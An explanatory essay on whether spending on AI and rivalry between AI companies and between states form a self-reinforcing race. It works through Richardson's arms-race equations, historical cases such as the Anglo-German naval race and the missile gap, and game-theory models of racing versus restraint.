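# How AI spending, AI capability and fear of rivals can reinforce one another

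## The claim and its parts

Companies and governments are spending very large sums on artificial intelligence (AI), and one common explanation is that they are reacting to each other. A company or country that spends more gets more capable AI. This frightens its rivals into spending more, and their progress frightens the first spender into increasing its spending again. Many people who hold this view also warn that the contest could go beyond spending and lead to trade restrictions, hurried safety work, sabotage or war.

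Google and OpenAI have gone through something like one round of this. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most observers still regarded Google as the leader in AI research. Google declared an internal "Code Red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search. Google then spent three years catching up. Its parent company, Alphabet, put $91.45 billion into data centres, servers and other long-lasting assets in 2025, according to The Star's *Alphabet says capex may double to US$185bil* (2026). That November Google released Gemini 3, which had strong results in mathematics and code. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive told his staff that he was declaring his own Code Red, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (2025). In February 2026 Alphabet announced plans to spend $175 billion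 to $185 billion that year, at least $59 billion more than analysts had expected. In April a third company, Anthropic, announced a stronger model, Mythos. OpenAI then wrote to investors that its early push for computing capacity gave it the advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

The order of events fits the story but is weak evidence that one event caused the next. OpenAI reportedly responded to Gemini 3 by moving resources to ChatGPT, delaying its advertising plans and promising a new model within a week, not by building a new data centre. Its expansion had begun well before then. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. When Pichai explained Alphabet's plans to investors, he cited "extraordinary demand" from customers (Fortune,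 2026), not competition from OpenAI.

### Five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Spending buys capability.
2. Rivals see that capability, or the spending itself, as a threat.
3. Perceived threat makes them spend or act.
4. The reaction is strong enough to amplify or sustain the growth.
5. The contest spreads to more dangerous forms of competition.

The spending is mostly capital expenditure (capex), which is money for long-lasting assets, in this case data centres, chips and power supply. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. They are buying compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

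Premises 1 to 3 together describe the full feedback loop. The loop might still operate if premise 1 were false, because a rival who believes that data centres produce capability will still be alarmed by them. Premise 4 is about the size of the effect, and someone can accept the first three premises but think the effect too small to matter. Premise 5 is a separate claim, because two companies could outspend each other for decades without anyone resorting to sabotage, and a sudden lead could provoke an attack without any spiral of spending before it.

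Part of the alarm is about where the technology may be heading. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defines it more loosely as AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and reserves "superintelligence" for intelligence beyond that of humans. Anyone who believes the first country to build such systems will dominate the rest has reason to see each advance by a rival as a step towards defeat. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) starts from the expectation that the race, particularly between the United States and China, will probably intensify as AGI comes within reach.

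### Loops that grow and loops that settle

In a reinforcing loop, a rise in one quantity causes changes that raise it further. In a balancing loop, such as a thermostat, the resulting changes reduce it. AI spending has several balancing loops. More building makes power, land and equipment scarcer, which slows building. Pichai expected Alphabet to be short of supply throughout 2026. Higher capex can also worry shareholders, which makes the next increase harder to justify.

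Each side in a rivalry may want only to close the gap with the other. On its own, that is a balancing loop, since the effort stops when the gap is gone. But when one side catches up, it opens a gap for the other, so the two balancing loops together form a reinforcing loop, even if neither side wants a race.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on its gain, the strength of mutual reaction divided by the strength of restraint. Suppose each of two rivals answers every new dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents of its own. One extra dollar then leads to another 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and the total levels off at two dollars. If each answers with $1.10 instead, every response is larger than the one before and the total has no limit. Lewis Fry Richardson put this reasoning into equations in his work on arms races. Premise 4 covers loops that amplify spending and then settle, as well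 as the runaway kind that people usually picture as a race. Loops that settle take much less to bring about.

### Firms and states

The argument covers two contests. In one, companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta compete for customers, staff and investors. In the other, governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete for economic and military power. A company that falls behind loses revenue, while a state that falls behind may fear for its safety. A government can impose a common limit on all the companies under it, but no higher authority can impose one on the United States and China. Axios reported that by September 2026 AI executives and researchers were asking for such limits on companies because they did not believe they could safely slow down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered by pointing to the contest between states: "We can't pause.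 You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

On the Chinese side, Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that officials feared the model could serve as an offensive cyber weapon. They were considering a list of countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. These reports show alarm and perhaps the start of a reaction, but China's data-centre programme was probably not a response to Mythos. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a five-year plan of about 2 trillion yuan that would fuel Beijing's ambition to surpass the United States in AI. Officials had named the same sum at a press conference in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos, as Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out. The plan works out at some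 $59 billion a year, about a third of what Alphabet alone meant to spend in 2026.

The rivalries between companies and between states overlap in several places. For example, a company built Mythos to compete with other companies, and it alarmed a foreign government. Companies also invoke the state rivalry in their dealings with Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this habit back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. If companies stir up fear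 to win money and lighter regulation, then some of the "perceived threat" in premise 2 is a product of lobbying, though the spending that follows is still real.

A call for restraint in the race between AI companies can become a provocation in the race between countries. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. The essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with a rebuke. That same weekend Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". His reasons, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), included that other companies would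 build the models anyway and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply to everyone.

### Three things that look similar

Ordinary commercial competition can produce the same spending figures. Two supermarkets may both open branches in a growing town, even if each would have done so without the other. AI companies also have customers to serve. In July 2026, Alphabet expected to turn more than half of its cloud backlog (contracts signed but not yet fulfilled) into revenue within 24 months, according to Outlook Business' *Google Parent Alphabet Doubles Down on AI*. The loop explains a company's spending only to the extent that the company would spend less if its rivals stood still. Mark Zuckerberg's reason for raising Meta's spending, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", is consistent with both explanations, although he also said that he wanted Meta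 to lead a fast-moving race.

A financial bubble is also a reinforcing loop, but it works through prices. People buy an asset because its price is rising, and their buying raises the price further. City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates* describes investors whose fear of missing out outweighs their caution, but they fear missing a profit rather than a rival's model. The difference between the two mechanisms shows when investors sell a company's shares because of its spending and the company spends anyway. Meta's shares plunged after Zuckerberg's announcement, covered in Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025), and Alphabet's fell 4 percent in after-hours trading when it raised its spending plans in July 2026. These episodes are only weak evidence against the bubble explanation, since by February 2026 Alphabet's stock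 had gained 76 percent in about 13 months. The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion when Altman declared his Code Red, so a rival's better model threatened its funding as well as its product.

AI systems could also help to build better AI systems, so that progress feeds on itself inside a single laboratory. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Even a company with a world monopoly could have this loop. It still matters to the argument about rivals, because each dollar would buy more capability and competitors would have reason to fear that a small lead might soon become a large one.

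### Is it an arms race?

News reports and politicians often call all this an "AI arms race". Many scholars object, and Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives two reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Second, military spending on AI is too small to meet the test Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, under which an arms race involves abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic forces. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. One estimate put US defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, roughly 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

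The figures have changed since. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. The request evidently covers less than the $5 billion estimate did. But Wallace's threshold applies to a country's whole military budget, and an item of this size barely changes the total even when it grows quickly. Alphabet's plan in February 2026 to roughly double its capital spending in a year would exceed Wallace's threshold for growth, but the money is not military. Scharre's verdict therefore holds under Wallace's definition. Other scholars mostly agree with it. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they tend to reject "arms race" for AI competition as a whole and prefer terms such as "technology race", though they accept that such a race could include an arms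 race in military uses of AI.

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, but does not conclude that it is harmless. The term, which he takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes a situation in which the steps one side takes to be safer make the other side less safe. Charles Glaser has argued that this need not be bad in itself, since a weaker opponent may be easier to deter. But if the opponent builds up in response, both sides may end up with the same military balance as before and less money, or with a worse kind of war. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, which led to more suffering on both sides and no significant advantage for either.

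The loop could exist even if the critics are right to reject the term "arms race". Wallace's test counts only military spending, but a government can also be alarmed by a rival's civilian data centre or commercial model. AI's general-purpose character, the main reason for rejecting the label, may even add to the fear. Steam and steel were general-purpose technologies too, and by 1914, according to Scharre's own history of industrialisation, the Europeans who had adopted them early occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Wallace also excludes growth that comes from domestic forces, but a loop can be one of several causes of spending. And a loop with a gain below 1 can add a good deal to spending without reaching the growth rates of a classic arms race.

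Calling AI competition a race may itself have effects. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that the arms-race framing shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy. Transformer warns that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling, and gives an example from a Shanghai conference in summer 2025. The US government had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

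## Arms-race equations and what past races showed

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and Quaker, began trying to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Two of those equations, on arms races, became the usual starting point for later work. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

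### Richardson's equations

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the amounts of arms that two rivals hold, and dx/dt is the speed at which x is growing. The term ky is the reaction to the rival, so x grows faster the more the rival has. The term −ax is restraint, which Richardson called fatigue because the expense of keeping up a large armoury slows further growth. The constant g is a standing grievance or ambition, which makes a country arm even if its rival has nothing. It is negative for a contented country. The second equation describes the rival in the same way.

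The two sides can settle only where both speeds are zero. There, the first equation gives x = (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit of y eventually raises x by k/a. Likewise, each extra unit of x raises y by l/b. A one-unit rise in x therefore leads to a further rise in x of (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab, which is the loop gain. If ab is greater than kl, the gain is below 1 and the two sides settle at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If kl is greater than ab, the growth has no limit. For the rivals who answer each dollar with 50 cents, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

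The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the formal proof. The distance from the settling point is a weighted sum of two exponentials of the form e^(λt), where the two values of λ are the solutions of λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are real, and they add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. Both are therefore negative and the distance shrinks to zero exactly when ab is greater than kl.

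The grievances g and h do not appear in this condition, so they affect the level at which the two sides' arms settle but not whether they settle. Even two contented countries can end up in a runaway race if they react strongly enough to each other's arms and start with enough of their own. Richardson concluded that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

He also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two, K(y − x), instead of to the rival's whole arsenal. This version always settles, because the −Kx term adds restraint and keeps the gain below 1. In this model, a runaway requires at least one side to want more than parity.

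### A worked example

Suppose two identical rivals have a = b = 0.5 per year and g = h = 1. Each then settles at 1/(0.5 − k). The last column of the table shows the level each would reach after ten years, starting from 2.

| Reaction (k = l) | Loop gain | Settles at | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | never | 22.6 |

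With k = 0.45, the two sides' reactions to each other multiply spending tenfold, but spending still levels off. Rivalry could therefore account for much of AI spending even if that spending eventually levels off.

Near the threshold, small changes can move the settling point a long way. If restraint fell from 0.5 to 0.46 while k stayed at 0.45, the settling point would rise from 20 to 100. A loop near the threshold also settles slowly. With k = 0.45, the rivals need about 14 years to cover half the distance to 20, and in the meantime their growth looks much like a runaway. After two years they reach 3.7, compared with 4.7 in the runaway case. The yearly increases differ more clearly, because they shrink when the loop is settling and grow when it is running away.

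More rivals make a runaway easier. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair would be stable alone. If a third identical rival joins the example with k = 0.3, each side reacts to two others with a combined strength of 0.6. That exceeds its restraint of 0.5, so the three escalate without limit instead of levelling off at 5 as two rivals did. At least four large American companies compete in AI, although a company may react only to the leader's spending and not to everyone's combined.

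### What the terms would mean for AI

For AI, x could be yearly capex, the stock of compute, or the capability of the best model. The choice matters because, as Smith points out, spending is an input, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, changed his definition of x to threats minus co-operation, so that trade between rivals offset their arms. AI rivals also co-operate. For example, Google competes with Anthropic and also rents it computing capacity.

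The restraint terms would cover shortages of power and equipment, the limits of a company's cash, and nervous shareholders. If x is a stock of compute, they would also cover the ageing of chips, which a company must replace to keep its stock from shrinking. Unlike battleships, data centres earn money. Revenue from customers weakens restraint, and the demand behind it belongs in g, alongside the ambition to build AGI. If AI spending rises by a larger amount every year, then in Richardson's model with identical rivals, either the gain is above 1 or one of the "constants" has changed, for instance because customers want more, and we cannot tell which from the spending figures alone.

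The lags would be the time it takes to notice a rival's progress, decide on a response and build it. Secrecy causes part of the delay in noticing. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can see a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, and a longer lag lets the company build a larger lead before they respond.

Delays can destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, applied the same delay to reaction and restraint and calculated the longest delay at which the two sides still settle. Their formula gives a limit of about 2.0 years for the worked example with k = 0.3, and about 1.65 years with k = 0.45. With longer delays, the two sides overshoot the settling point by more each time, and in this example they swing in opposite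 directions, so the lead keeps changing hands. This result depends on restraint being delayed too. If each side responds to its own costs immediately and only its view of the rival is out of date, the race settles whenever ab exceeds kl, however long the delay.

Richardson knew that his model left out choice. He said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Unlike players in game theory, the countries in his model do not look ahead, bargain, or hold back in the hope that the rival will do the same. The model also leaves out technical progress, though a new kind of weapon can make existing stocks nearly worthless and let a country that was behind start on equal terms. Smith also cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the model fails for technologies with increasing returns, in which each further investment yields more than the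 last. The race may then have several equilibria, and the weaker side may switch to a different kind of weapon instead of trying to match the stronger.

### Telling a loop from parallel growth

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. For simplicity, he assumed that the two alliances reacted to each other equally strongly (k) and had equal restraint (a). Adding the two equations leaves k − a as the only number that controls the rate of growth. When he plotted each year's increase against the size of the total, the four points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Its slope implied that k exceeded a by 0.73 per year, which in his model means a runaway race.

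But the line does not show that the alliances were reacting to each other. The same line could have appeared if each alliance had ignored the other and its budget had grown because rising spending gave arms makers and officers more influence. Smith calls this an identification problem, because quite different models predict the same figures. Two countries' military budgets may also grow together because both countries are responding to a third.

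Splitting the total by alliance helps a little. French and Russian spending rose 26 percent between 1909 and 1912, while German and Austrian spending rose 12 percent. In 1913 alone, German and Austrian spending rose 31 percent. A delayed German reaction would explain this, but so would the Balkan Wars, which began in October 1912 and alarmed all four governments.

Three tests can help to separate a loop from parallel growth:

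1. **Timing:** the response follows the rival's move, after a plausible delay.
2. **Records:** the people who made the decision cited the rival, preferably in private papers as well as in speeches.
3. **Excess:** the response is larger than the party's own needs explain.

Timing alone is weak evidence, and a government may respond to a forecast before its rival has done anything. Records can mislead because ministers who want money have a reason to name a foreign enemy. The excess test is the only one of the three that measures the strength of the reaction, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires an estimate of what the party would have spent if its rival had done nothing new. A loop exists only if both sides react, so if l is zero, the loop gain is zero however large k is.

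### The Anglo-German naval race

With its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, hoped it would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. For years Britain hardly reacted. Fear of France and Russia drove British building until well after 1906, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

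The timing fits a loop better from 1905 onwards. That year Tirpitz learned that Britain was planning a new class of battleship and decided to match it. The first of the class, HMS Dreadnought, was worth two or three older battleships, so Britain's large existing fleet lost much of its value. Germany added ships of the new type to its programme in 1906. In 1908 it raised its building rate from three large armoured ships a year to four. Britain ordered two that year, but eight in 1909, after a public scare about secret German building.

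The records also suggest that Britain was reacting to Germany. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would build the last four of the eight ships. He said that the government had examined "the conditions of shipbuilding in foreign countries", and he reminded Parliament that Germany had laid down eleven large ships in three years to Britain's eight, as The Spectator (1909) reported. Seligmann (2010) found that the navy had received intelligence, much of it accurate, that Germany was gathering materials to build faster. Some historians had suspected the navy of inventing the danger to get its ships. The reaction was slow, however. McKenna told Parliament that the navy had known of the expansion at Krupp, the German arms maker, since the winter of 1907–08, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of debates. At that time it had seen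 no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of schedule.

The result of the excess test is less clear. In 1905 the navy had declared that Britain needed four large armoured ships a year, a figure that a member of Parliament later quoted to McKenna, as recorded in Hansard. The eight ships of 1909 were double that rate, but Britain had laid down only eight in the previous three years, so the average over the four years was exactly four a year. The order can therefore be seen as a return to Britain's own plan. However, the Liberal government had been trying to save money for social programmes, and many of its ministers thought four ships were enough for 1909. Without the German scare, it would probably have stayed below the 1905 rate. The 1905 standard was not independent of rivals either, since Britain had long measured its fleet against the next two largest navies.

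Germany and Britain could not both meet their aims. Germany wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, and by 1912 Britain's declared aim was a fleet 60 percent larger than Germany's. If each side builds towards its target, the loop gain is the product of the two ratios, 0.67 × 1.6, or about 1.07. Because this is slightly above 1, the race would have had no end on those aims alone.

The naval race between Britain and Germany stopped because of money. The British government raised new taxes, though doing so caused a constitutional crisis, while German leaders struggled to raise any and faced growing demands to put the army first. Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British total, which was short of its two-thirds target. According to 1914-1918-online, the race was decided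 almost as soon as it began and did not cause the decision for war, though it fed the hostility beforehand. Shipbuilders, newspapers and navy leagues in both countries also made cuts politically difficult. The evidence supports a feedback loop from about 1908 to 1912, on top of naval programmes that both countries had begun for other reasons.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate of the actual Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.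 The true number was probably four. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States had dozens of ICBMs and 96 missiles on submarines.

The timing only partly fits. A month after Sputnik, a panel advising President Eisenhower urged him to raise the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600. Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes, accepted only part of its advice. US defence spending rose from $45.4 billion in the 1957 fiscal year to $49.6 billion in 1961, an increase of about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation. Work on the Atlas ICBM and the submarine-launched Polaris had begun before Sputnik. The larger build-up came under John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. Kennedy still asked Congress in March for more Polaris submarines and for twice the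 capacity to produce Minuteman, a newer ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles.

McNamara explained the American missile buildup in a speech in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many more, and the United States had insured itself against that possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed such a large arsenal. The speech is good evidence that the United States was reacting to its rival, although McNamara was defending his own record.

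Much of the excess seems to have come from domestic politics. In David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House advisers calculate that 450 Minuteman missiles would do as much good as the 950 McNamara is requesting. McNamara agrees, but explains that 950 is the smallest number he can safely take to Congress. Congress wanted so many partly because it feared the Soviet Union, though, so the two causes are hard to separate.

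The episode means that the y in Richardson's term ky has to represent what one side believes about the other. American officials built real missiles in response to hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist, and Soviet planners could count the American ones. The Soviet Union built up in turn, but a simple reaction to American numbers does not explain why it kept going after the American ICBM force stopped growing in 1967. By 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers built or under construction, compared with America's 1,054.

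### How well the equations fit real spending

Smith concludes that data on countries over time provide limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. In one of the better cases, India and Pakistan, military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed signs of a steady action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries acquired nuclear weapons. Later statistical work suggests that Pakistan's spending responds to India's, but India's does not respond specifically to Pakistan's. If that is right, the two countries' spending does not form a reinforcing loop.

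Poor fits do not prove that the rivals were ignoring each other. Researchers have to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a delay and a list of other influences, and a test may fail only because one of these choices was wrong. A determined researcher can also keep adjusting them until the equations fit. More fundamentally, Dunne and Smith (2007) argue in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* that the strength of reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time, and they found that most studies support this. A k estimated from one decade may therefore not apply to the next.

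Comparisons across many countries give clearer results, because they estimate an average reaction. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, used data on up to 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, averaged over five-year periods. After allowing for wars, income, population, democracy and the risk of rebellion, they found that when neighbours spent one percentage point more of their GDP on the military, a country spent about 0.6 points more of its own. For two neighbours who react to each other this way, the loop gain is 0.603 squared, or 0.36, as in the worked example that settles at 5. If a shock makes both want to spend one point more, each ends up spending about 2.5 points more. If it affects only one of them, that country ends up spending about 1.6 points more and its neighbour about 0.9.

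On this estimate, the typical military rivalry amplifies spending considerably before spending levels off. But the figure may overstate the role of fear. Collier and Hoeffler point out that governments that don't know how much defence they need may simply copy their neighbours.

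## Game-theory models of the AI race

Richardson's equations describe how strongly two sides react to each other, and game theory tries to explain why. A game-theory model sets out each side's choices, assigns each side a payoff for every outcome, and works out what each would choose if it thought ahead about its rival. With AI, one of the outcomes may be a disaster that hurts both sides, such as the loss of human control over a very capable system. The kind of game the two sides are in can depend on how likely they think that disaster is.

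People who believe that nobody can stop the race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes the argument as "if we don't build it, they will".

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, either to race or to show restraint. A side that races alone gets 10, and the side it leaves behind gets 0. If both restrain themselves each gets 6, and if both race each gets 5. A disaster replaces these payoffs with −20 for both. It cannot happen if both show restraint. Its probability is p if one side races and q if both do. A side that races alone therefore expects 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. One side's expected payoffs are:

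| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 6 | −20p |
| Racing | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25q |

Against a restrained rival, racing pays only if 10 − 30p is more than 6, which means that p is below about 0.13. Against a racing rival, restraint is better only if −20p is more than 5 − 25q, which means that q is above 0.2 + 0.8p. Depending on what the two sides believe about p and q, they can be in any of four games:

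| p | q | Racing alone | Both race | Left behind | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 2.5 | −1 | Always race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 4 | −2.5 | −4 | Do what the rival does | Assurance game |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 4 | −7.5 | −4 | Always restrain | Restraint always best |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 7 | −3.75 | −2 | Do the opposite of the rival | Chicken |

The assurance game has two equilibria, one where both sides race and one where both show restraint. In each, neither side would change its choice on its own. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will show restraint only if it trusts the other to do the same. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, a side does better to show restraint if it thinks its rival is at least 43 percent likely to do so. With p = 0.14 and q = 0.2, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, that threshold rises to 93 percent.

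Of the four games, the assurance game fits the idea of a reinforcing loop best, because each side races if and only if it expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma each side races anyway, so news that the rival has sped up does not change its choice. If the sides could also choose how hard to race, the news might matter, because in the first row racing gains a side 2.5 against a restrained rival and 3.5 against a racing one. In chicken, one side's racing makes the other hold back, which is a balancing loop.

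The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one side believes the figures in the first row and the other, more worried, believes those in the second. The first side races whatever the other does. If the worried side knows this, it races too, because it expects −2.5 from racing and −4 from pausing alone. It would have kept to a mutual pause, and races only because its rival is less afraid.

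### Beliefs about risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a game. Each country chooses either a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

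If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline, its chance of being first rises by 0.5 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and its cost is c. If the gain exceeds the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost exceeds the gain, it is an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when c rises above 2.

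In this model, if its rival races, a country always does better to race too, however large c is. This is because the model assumes that one racer is enough to impose all of c on both countries. The worked example gives the same result if q equals p. But if each racer brings its own independent chance of disaster, then q = 2p − p², and restraint becomes the best reply to a rival that races once p passes 0.2. The best reply can therefore depend on whether a second project adds to the danger or the leading project alone determines it. A second project could add danger by hurrying the leader, or by producing another system that might go wrong.

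Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the more hopeful result that a pause can be in a state's own interest even if its rival races. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. In their model, a state that pauses is slower but safe, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W is how much more the winner gets. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. Another parameter, σ, measures how uncertain the contest is. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory.

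For two equally capable states, their formulas give these limits:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, the states are in an assurance game. A government that thought human extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would pause in all three cases, even if its rival did not. Greater uncertainty helps because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

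A lead changes the result. Suppose that W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and that the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader will pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and its main fear is a catastrophe. The laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, so between these two values only the leader pauses.

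Two of the model's assumptions favour a pause. First, when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to slow and careful development than to giving up superintelligence. Second, the 15 percent figure comes from surveys of how likely researchers think very bad outcomes from AI are, but the model requires only the part of that risk that a race adds and a pause would remove.

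Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks), and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing worry, but C is measured relative to the value of winning. A more capable model can make a government both more afraid of losing control and more eager to win, and if the two rise together, the game stays the same.

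Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the motive for racing is also a reason for restraint. A state that races because it believes superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage must expect its rivals to believe the same, so the race raises the risk of a war between great powers as well as of losing control of the superintelligence. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

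### Time and monitoring

Real rivals choose repeatedly and can punish each other for breaking a promise. Abraham and colleagues add this to their model by giving AGI some probability of arriving in each round, with the countries earning smaller returns from AI until it does. Each country promises restraint but threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Suppose the gain is 2 and c = 1, as before, which makes the one-off game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each country earns 1 a round if both show restraint and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5 and the other earns nothing. Their condition then implies that the threat deters cheating as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any one round. If the countries believe AGI is more likely than that, they expect too little time to punish cheating, so belief in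 an imminent breakthrough can start a race between countries that had shown restraint.

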